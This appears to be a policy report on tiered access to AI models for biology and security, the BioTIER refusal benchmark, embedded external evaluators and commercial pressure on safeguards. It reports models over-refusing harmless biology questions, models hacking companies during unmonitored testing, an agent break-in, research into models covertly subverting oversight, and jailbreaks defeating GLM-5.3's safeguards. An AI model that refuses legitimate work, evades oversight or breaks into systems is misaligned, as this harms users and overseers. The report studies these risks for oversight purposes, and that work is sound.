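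The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans a platform of this kind. Carter and Olsen write in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that users will face stricter verification for riskier tools and datasets. Carter advises CEPI and co-wrote the NTI framework, so CEPI's choice isn't an independent endorsement of that framework. CEPI wants clear, objective criteria fixed in advance, while participants at a workshop it held in Nairobi in March 2026 wanted decisions about trusted users to depend on context. Both approaches are reasonable, but they conflict when an applicant has unusual evidence. The platform is also meant for outbreaks, when there is little time to check users, so laboratories would have to qualify beforehand. Technical development has just begun, and there are no results yet.

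A single grade works better for specialised tools than for general-purpose models. Under a rule like Toh and Jain's, one dangerous ability could put a whole general model in a high tier, and that tier would apply even to questions about photosynthesis. OpenAI and Anthropic instead keep their general models widely available and loosen the biology safeguards for approved customers.

### OpenAI's two routes

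OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organisations that want to use the company's mainline, general-purpose models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit their institution's mission. Permitted uses range from vaccine development and clinical work to supervised teaching and regulatory compliance, but a customer may only do what it described in its application. OpenAI can then compare the customer's requests with that description, much as *Know Your Scientist* proposes.

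The terms address threats from inside the institution. The customer must declare that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as regular access reviews, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. It must also report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. The work has to be "institutionally authorized", though the published terms don't mention a biosafety committee.

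A customer also agrees to cover certain third-party claims against OpenAI if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms. This gives the institution a financial reason to supervise its staff. But no university could pay for an epidemic, and the clause may deter small laboratories that present little risk. The terms also let OpenAI suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and don't mention an appeal.

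Organisations that want OpenAI's most capable biology models must apply for GPT-Rosalind, a separate series for life sciences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the series on 16 April as a research preview for qualified enterprise customers in the United States. Customers had to conduct legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict access to approved users in a secure environment. Early users included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute.

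Rosalind seems to be better than a general model at some tasks, but not all. It beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills. In another test, the company Dyno Therapeutics asked it to predict how unpublished RNA sequences would function. The best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. Taking the best of ten overstates the model's usefulness if a scientist can't tell which attempt is best, but the result suggests that access could matter a lot to some laboratories.

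On 11 September, OpenAI ended the preview and opened Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October. A laboratory in Pakistan or Kenya is no longer ineligible just because of its location, but it still has to meet OpenAI's governance and security conditions, which is easier for a large drug company. The update gave no results from the preview, such as how many applicants OpenAI had rejected or whether any customer had misused the model, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI learned enough from five months of restricted access to justify the change.

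Two separate routes avoid a problem with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which combined fewer refusals with greater skill at attacks. A laboratory that is satisfied with a general model can ask for trusted access without qualifying for a more capable one. However, neither OpenAI page lists the requests that approval allows, so a laboratory can't easily tell which route it needs.

### Anthropic's access to Mythos for biologists

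Anthropic's 2025 classifier exemptions were an early form of biology access. Its newer Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic describes as "more permissive for biology-related work", which implies that some biology safeguards remain.

The strongest model in the programme is Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and vetted organisations can use it for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic retains biologists' data for its usual 30 days, without the exception it makes for some cybersecurity customers.

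A drug company may dislike this as much as a bank would, because its prompts may describe molecules it hasn't patented yet. Logs held by the customer would suit large drug companies, as long as someone other than the project's managers sees the alerts.

Benchmark results give a rough idea of who needs Mythos. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, so the safeguards had little effect on performance in this test. They would hinder a toxicologist far more, because Fable redirects many of the questions she asks every day. Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

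Some of those specialists might manage with a weaker model. In a test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. A provider could therefore offer protein designers a less restricted Opus first and reserve Mythos for work that needs it. But because the gap is so small, the provider can't assume Opus is safe to unlock on the grounds that it is weaker overall.

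### What BioTIER found in 52 models

A provider that wants to divide biology more finely needs to decide which questions belong in which tier. *BioTIER*, a benchmark developed at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, proposes a division and tests how closely existing models follow it (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of review.

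| Group | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Narrow subjects with the highest risk | Nobody, except specially vetted researchers testing safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including harmless questions close to dangerous subjects | Everyone |

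The team ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. A response counted as a refusal if the provider's filter blocked it, or if at least two of three smaller AI models judged that it lacked the substance the user had asked for. A full answer with a warning didn't count as a refusal. Since the models were answering as they would for the general public, they were supposed to refuse both the catastrophe and the dual-use prompts.

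| Model | Catastrophe and dual-use prompts refused | Related Biology prompts answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% in May, 52.3% in July | About 98% or more in May |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% in May, 73.5% in July | About 98% or more in May |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 47.1% | About 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | Close to 100% |

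Most models answered nearly all the harmless questions, but many also answered most of the dangerous ones. The strictest models refused too many harmless questions, mostly ones close to dangerous subjects. Sonnet 4.6 refused almost a quarter of the harmless prompts. Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other companies' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Letting everyone ask how something works in general, while restricting detailed instructions, might therefore reduce wrongful refusals.

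Stricter safeguards don't always make a model answer fewer harmless prompts. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose by 28 percentage points, while its answer rate on the harmless ones changed by no more than about two. An API filter produced nearly all its refusals in July and none in May. A newer model, Beam, refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That was the second-highest refusal rate among the 13 models compared.

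SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that only a minority of general-access models have a problem with wrongly refusing legitimate science. This finding offers working scientists limited reassurance, because the Related Biology prompts were generally shorter and more conceptual than the others, while laboratory scientists often ask long, practical questions. The dual-use prompts cover more of what specialists need, but the benchmark rewards models for refusing them.

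The results also don't show how much harm a refusal prevents. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, so anyone refused by Claude could ask it instead. But Marshall and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct or useful, and a weaker model may give a confident answer that fails in the laboratory. They cite a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall help with laboratory work, though any effect was hard to detect because many participants in both groups failed to finish. Newer models may help more. Marshall and colleagues' test also used single questions with no attempts to get around the safeguards, so a model that refused them might still answer a persistent user.

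### What a single default model can't do

No single default setting can both protect the public and serve verified researchers, however accurate the model is. Protecting the public means the model should refuse all 398 catastrophe and dual-use prompts, but for verified researchers it should refuse only the 249 catastrophe prompts, or 62.6% of the total.

Sonnet 4.6 answered only about 14 of the 398 prompts on average. Marshall and colleagues think verified researchers should get answers to the 149 dual-use prompts, but even if all 14 answers were to those prompts, the model refused at least 90% of them. Loosening the default would help these researchers, but it would give everyone else the same answers. A tiered system can keep the public default strict and answer the dual-use prompts only for approved accounts.

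BioTIER tested defaults, so it doesn't show that any provider's tiers work this way. A provider could check its own tiers by running the same prompts from an ordinary account and a verified one. The ordinary account should get refusals for both dangerous groups, and the verified account only for the catastrophe prompts. The provider should publish the result for each group separately, because a combined score can be misleading. A model would also score 62.6% if it refused every dual-use prompt but only 100 of the 249 catastrophe prompts, which would be bad for both researchers and the public.

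Marshall and colleagues recognise that access for verified researchers would raise the usual vetting problems, such as shared credentials and uneven supervision by institutions. They also recommend keeping restrictions on select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins that US law regulates, even for verified researchers. Some laboratories work with these agents legally and might need a model's help. A provider could offer them a narrower tier that requires a specific project, a biosafety officer's approval and retained logs. Access would cover only the agent in the approved project and end when the project does.

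## Giving access to researchers who study the models

A virologist who asks a model for help with a vaccine is using it as a tool, and the biology tiers exist for people like her. A researcher who studies the model itself might ask the same question to find out whether it refuses, or whether the provider's claims about it are true. Terms written for the virologist can make that research impossible. For example, OpenAI's biology customers are allowed to do only the work they described in their applications, but safety tests often consist of asking for things no honest customer would want.

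### What testing a model requires

A tester may need a helpful-only model, a version without safeguards. If a classifier blocks a dangerous question, the tester learns that the classifier works, but not whether the model could have answered. A helpful-only model lets the tester measure that directly. It is also the version a thief would most want to steal, so the provider has a good reason to keep it on its own machines.

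Researchers also need the model version to stay the same. GPT-5.5 refused noticeably fewer of BioTIER's dangerous prompts in July than in May, so two teams could report very different results for "GPT-5.5" and both be right. The tester's account history can distort results too. A researcher who sends hostile prompts for a week might get flagged, and GPT-6 Astra might then refuse requests that it would answer for a newly registered attacker.

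Researchers need internal data to answer some questions. OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4, but external tests have often covered only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that this is too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally, and that the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. For example, OpenAI ran the test behind the Hugging Face break-in without its production safeguards, and nobody could have learned this from a public model.

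In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) quotes a similar concern from Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who said companies' published tests may not represent how they use their models. Anthropic's models were also running without their usual monitoring and classifiers when they hacked three companies during testing.

Finally, researchers need to be able to publish findings the provider dislikes. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found the evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but on the basis of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.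 If METR had been allowed to publish only its agreement, readers would have thought the original argument was sound.

Researchers can meet some of these needs without anyone's permission by studying open-weight models. They can keep a fixed copy and remove its safeguards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models with "no company involvement". But researchers can learn little from a downloaded model about how its developer monitors its own staff, and results from one model may not apply to another.

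### Four ways to provide access

| Option | What the researcher gets | Independence | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API credits | Usually the same model and safeguards as other customers | The provider chooses the projects, but the researcher usually controls the results | Low for the provider; the researcher pays for any further use |
| Safe harbour | Protection from lawsuits, and perhaps from suspension, but no extra access | High, because the provider doesn't have to approve the project | Low, apart from staff to handle reports and disputes |
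| Bug bounty | A reward for particular failures, and sometimes a special test version | The provider sets the scope, the price and often the rules on publication | The provider pays for results; the researcher may work for nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, data and staff | Depends on the contract, since the provider controls the building and the data | High for both sides |

Credits suit small, repeatable tests of single questions better than studies of agents, although agents caused the worst incidents of 2026. In 2025, OpenAI offered researchers up to $1,000 in credits. A test the size of BioTIER produces 5,420 answers per model, which would cost about $217 if each answer were 1,000 tokens long and output cost $40 per million tokens, as it does for Mythos 5.2. But a long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, so $1,000 would pay for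 only eleven.

Bounties are good at finding a serious failure but bad at measuring how common failures are. They also give nobody a reason to report that a safeguard wrongly refuses nurses, unless the provider pays for such reports. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for defeating its biology safeguards required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It makes sense to keep a working method secret, but a provider can still publish how many people succeeded and how long it took to fix the problem.

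The table below shows what three large providers have offered. The credits and bounties are from 2025, and providers change these terms often.

| Provider | Credits | Bounties | Evaluators with internal access, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Up to $1,000 | Up to $100,000 for security flaws; $25,000 for defeating biology safeguards | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Anthropic | Free credits for safety research | Up to $25,000 for defeating biology safeguards | METR, with less access for others |
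| Google | Credits for academics | Up to $30,000 for AI security flaws, excluding jailbreaks | METR, in a pilot |

Google's pilot also included Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the unedited text of their reasoning.

### The safe-harbour proposal

A *safe harbour* is a promise, by a company or in law, not to punish good-faith research that would otherwise break the rules. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI in March 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and hundreds of people signed an accompanying open letter. Providers' terms of service typically banned attempts to get around safeguards, so some researchers feared that they would lose their accounts or be sued for testing a model. Longpre and colleagues considered researcher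 access programmes a poor substitute because they had too little money, reached too few people and depended on the companies under study.

Researchers have asked for two kinds of protection. A *legal* safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A *technical* safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. To stop attackers from claiming this protection, a provider could let a trusted third party, such as a university, decide which accounts qualify. It could also have an independent reviewer examine suspensions.

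The legal promise poses little risk to a provider. It can still sue someone who steals customer data or sells an attack, because the promise depends on how people behave rather than whether they call themselves researchers. Protecting accounts from suspension is riskier. Such an account would be useful to a criminal, and a provider may not learn whether a user meant to report a flaw until long after the test. Registering accounts in advance, with the usual identity checks, would help. The provider should also be able to pause an account immediately if there are signs of theft or real victims, as long as an outsider reviews the decision soon afterwards.

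*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and another group of colleagues, proposes three changes to how researchers report AI flaws. The first is a standard report form, so that providers can reproduce and prioritise the flaws. The second is for providers to accept reports on a wide range of flaws, with legal protection for the people who send them. The third is a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others. Without such a system, a researcher has to find the right contact at every company and may have legal protection at only some of them.

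Companies have adopted parts of this. By 2024, OpenAI had extended its legal protection for security researchers to people studying model vulnerabilities and to academic safety research. Anthropic's disclosure policy protected people who reported security flaws. In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. These protections mainly cover lawsuits and don't necessarily stop an automated monitor from suspending an account, which is probably the more common problem for researchers who regularly send hostile prompts.

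A safe harbour also can't give researchers access to anything the public lacks. Researchers who want to know whether a company's internal monitoring works need access to its internal systems.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require what it describes as narrow redactions.

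Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can examine the unpublished information and tell the public what they concluded. Anthropic says these evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it. METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments and relies on donations, though companies give it free access and tokens.

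METR soon published two findings that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

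Redaction affected the evidence more than the conclusions. For the acceleration assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. But readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing this evidence, much of which METR said had several plausible interpretations.

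METR was allowed to disclose how much its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, though they can't fill them. A provider could narrow the gaps by showing the full report to a second group of evaluators who took no part in the first assessment and letting them say publicly whether they agreed.

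Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation, so she isn't a complete outsider. But she makes a good point about repeatability, because six people with a unique view of a company can produce findings that nobody else can check.

### OpenAI's four agreements

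Sam Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators at OpenAI would also have "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

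| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, after possible redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a later test of its monitors planned | Findings, after possible redactions |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | One report, after possible redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
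| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI shows how much the terms of access matter. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit's staff get six weeks of access from early December to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, some internal tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce isn't taking payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and approves the staff. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined.

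The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is hard to reconcile with the purpose of giving researchers inside access, since outsiders can already test released models to some extent. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can act on problems the public never hears about. This makes the ban less damaging, but the committee is part of the organisation being assessed.

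Apollo's terms are stronger on publication in one respect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms are weaker on conversations with staff. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was broken for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm it. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company some control over evidence from the people most likely to know about a failure.

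Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than auditing, as Mowshowitz also observes. Its help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check the way METR's work does.

### Critics' objections and Apollo's complaint

Critics mostly compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking with staff shows evaluators what they have missed. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

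Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer could not discuss a complaint about management with them without management finding out, so the rule is likely to silence the people evaluators should hear from.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, wrote that auditors need an employee's access and shouldn't be "hired to do a specific job". He is in a dispute with the company over his dismissal, but he has relevant experience as the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

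OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices and credits OpenAI for acting when nobody forced it to, but he considers Altman's promise unmet.

The Apollo agreement had problems within three weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team planned to investigate whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment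 as covering "one part of one model's training".

In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while discussions continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November and too little to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine.

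Chen's reply relies on the word "initial", and OpenAI had planned the assessment in two stages. But OpenAI's November description of the first stage listed several models and training checkpoints, monitoring systems, and records of flagged behaviour. If Meinke's account is accurate, OpenAI offered less than it had described even for the first stage. In the remarks Faisal reports, Chen didn't say which parts of the account were wrong. The two sides are still negotiating.

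If the scope stays that narrow, Apollo could examine part of its first question and very little of the others. Data from one model's training can't establish what other models did when staff used them. Readers could then mistake a reassuring report on one narrow question for a verdict on the company. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo accepted them partly because it could explain the limits in public. Without that right, outsiders might have learned of the disagreement only from a thin report months later, if at all.

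### Who should choose the researchers

In all these arrangements, the company being assessed chose its assessors. Suppose that, given the same evidence, three of ten competent groups would call the risk acceptable and seven would not. A company that can guess their views can appoint one of the three. That group's report would be honest, but it would still mislead the public about expert opinion.

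Evaluators that refuse payment still depend on developers to invite them back. Apollo's complaint could lead OpenAI or another developer to deny it access in the future, even if nobody ever says that was the reason. An evaluator that expects to ask for a broader assessment next year has a reason to keep its criticism polite.

Letting the provider choose the researchers is quick, and the provider knows what security its systems need. It also works tolerably well when the chosen group has a reputation to protect, as METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests. But that criticism depended more on METR's character than on the rules, since a provider could have chosen a more agreeable reviewer under the same contract.

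If an independent panel chose the evaluators, their next invitation would depend less on writing a favourable report. Providers could pay into a common fund, and the panel could match evaluators to assessments. It could refuse to appoint anyone until the provider had agreed to minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum already publishes a standard for such terms, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. But few people have the necessary skills, so panel members would often know the applicants or want the work themselves. The panel would also have no power over a provider that ignored it.

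The law could give a public body that power. Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but a regulator appoints bank examiners, and the bank can't choose a different one. Governments can also handle classified information about weapons, which a panel of academics usually can't. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company already works with the American and British testing institutes under voluntary agreements.

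Faisal reports that OpenAI opposes public oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. This is partly a funding problem, and the two institutes' tests of Kimi K3 show that they can do serious work, at least in cybersecurity. Political pressure is harder to fix. A government that wants its national companies to win may not appoint their harshest critics and may exclude foreign researchers altogether.

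| Who selects | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider | Fast, and familiar with the systems | Can favour sympathetic evaluators |
| An independent panel | Less dependent on any one company | Small pool of experts, and no power to demand access |
| A public body | Can handle secrets and could have legal authority | Political pressure and limited staff |

How researchers should be selected depends on the kind of access. A safe harbour's greatest strength is that it shouldn't require anyone to select them, though an outsider should settle disputes about whether a researcher acted in good faith. For small grants of API credits, a provider could check that applications are serious and then draw lots, so that it can't favour friendly projects. An embedded assessment has few places and much more influence, so a panel should appoint the researchers, or a public body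 if the evidence is classified.

The provider would still need to be able to reject individuals over security concerns or conflicts of interest. OpenAI already screens Transluce's staff for both. To prevent abuse, the provider should give the panel its reasons for each rejection, and the panel should publish how many people each provider has rejected.

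## Handling commercial pressure to reduce friction

A provider has a financial interest in where it sets its safety thresholds. Customers complain to sales staff when a model refuses a request, but nobody hears from the people who would have been harmed if it had helped an attacker. Decision-makers therefore hear more arguments for loosening safeguards than for keeping them, even if everyone involved is honest.

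Revenue can affect a provider's safeguards in three ways. Blocked customers may leave, the provider can sell looser access as a product, and its own rules can look expensive when a rival's are looser.

### Customers who leave

Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) summarises interviews, published in July 2026, in which several offensive security researchers described their frustration with American models. Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, complained of inconsistent answers and limits that changed almost daily, even inside the vetted programmes. He said this was pushing serious researchers towards downloadable models such as China's GLM series. An anonymous researcher at a smartphone component maker said that, outside Anthropic's verification programme, the tools became almost useless once they detected security work.

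Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of CrowdFense, had a different reason for using local models. His team kept vulnerability research and exploit development on them so that a sensitive flaw couldn't leak from the cloud or end up in training data. He found vetted access infantilising, but the team still used leading models for reverse engineering.

These complaints call for different responses. Thompson might stay if the limits were predictable, and approval might solve the anonymous researcher's problem. But a looser default wouldn't win back Stagno's exploit work, because he would still have to send the flaw to another company. A provider that blames all three cases on strict safeguards will overestimate what it could gain by loosening them.

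Nobody has published a count of customers who switched because of refusals. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that GLM-5.2 climbed the usage charts on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, and that its maker's share price had risen almost ninefold since January. Neither fact isolates the effect of safeguards. GLM-5.2 cost less than the leading American models and nearly matched them at coding, and it came out only in June. The charts also exclude anyone who runs the model privately, as Hugging Face did.

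A provider could use its own records to estimate the loss. Suppose 12% of accounts with wrongly blocked security requests leave within three months, compared with 9% of similar accounts without blocks. The blocks would then explain about a quarter of the departures in the first group. Customers can collect evidence too. *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's threat research group, Talos, advises security teams to track how often models refuse their requests and use the results to plan for more independence from providers.

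### Looser access as a product

Trusted access lets a provider win back some of these customers without loosening the default for everyone, and gives it a more permissive model to sell. GPT-5.6-Cyber was partly a response to researchers who had "encountered persistent refusals with the earlier model", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

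OpenAI's partner programme extends this market to other companies' customers. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reported that when the programme began in June, partners could use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in their security products and services. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that approved partners could use either Daybreak tier. The partner keeps control of the model, and customers get a product or a service that the partner's staff run.

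NCC Group was one of the named partners. Its chief scientist, Chris Anley, had argued in the July interviews that asking a model to exploit a bug can be a key step in confirming that the bug needs fixing. The programme lets firms like his do that work with an American model.

OpenAI promotes the programme to security firms as a chance to "Create differentiated offerings", and firms advertise their acceptance. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools* reports that Darktrace and Check Point both announced their selection. Cycode, which sells software security tools, announced that it had joined Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and that verified access strengthened its platform "across the board". Cycode plausibly needs the access because its product checks whether attackers could exploit a flaw in a particular application. But Anthropic vets applicants for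 legitimacy and security, so buyers can't judge from its approval whether Cycode's product works well.

A provider can reasonably charge for vetted access, since vetting and monitoring cost money, but it may come to depend on the partners who pay. Once dozens of firms have built products on a permissive model, tightening its safeguards could break those products, and the provider might hesitate to act on early signs of misuse. Its contracts should let it tighten safeguards immediately without paying a penalty. Partners should also test in advance whether their products still work with the stricter settings.

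### Rivals with looser rules

Some customers now compare models partly by how readily they help with attacks. David Slater works at Armadin, a company that builds security tools on leading models. In July, he told CyberScoop that Chinese models, especially GLM-5.2, had closed the gap in intelligence, endurance and "willingness", meaning readiness to help with offensive work.

GLM-5.3 is more capable than its predecessor and also easy to misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The paper acknowledges that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. The researchers work for Anthropic, which benefits if customers consider its rival reckless, so somebody else should repeat the comparison.

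Safeguards can also raise a provider's costs. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the break-in adds about 20% to the computing power required. OpenAI requires this monitoring for training its most capable models and applied it to all use of Astra with tools. If computing power makes up half the cost of serving a customer, the monitoring raises the total by 10%. A rival without the monitoring could charge less or keep a larger profit.

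### What safety frameworks allow when a competitor is lax

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, covers severe risks from biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision.

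If two companies both followed the requirement to stay more protective than a rival, they couldn't repeatedly undercut each other. OpenAI could loosen its safeguards until they were slightly stricter than a rival's, but the rival couldn't then use the same clause to loosen its own, because OpenAI would still be stricter. The requirement achieves much less when attackers can usually bypass the rival's safeguards, because almost any working classifier is more protective than that. The decision to loosen safeguards then depends on OpenAI's own judgment of whether overall risk would increase.

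The clause also applies to a whole capability area, although a rival model may be able to replace OpenAI's only for certain tasks. In July, Kimi K3 couldn't produce the most serious Chrome exploits, so its release would have been a poor reason to loosen safeguards on those exploits.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The clause's conditions don't apply to that judgment, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but on 1 September it was still applying the existing one to Astra, which it classified as its first model with critical cyber capabilities.

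Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. Before February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

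Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, but only for models capable enough to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic can't yet match. If a competitor lacks strong safety measures, Anthropic says it might still pause, but it doesn't commit to doing so. This version of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic listed it as current on 2 December.

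| | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a lax competitor may justify | Lower safeguards in the affected area | Going ahead without meeting the industry-wide recommendations |
| Who approves | OpenAI's leadership | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the comparison with competitors plays a major role |
| What the company must explain | That it has made an adjustment, with evidence that it remains more protective | How competitors compare, how this affected the decision, and the benefits of continuing |

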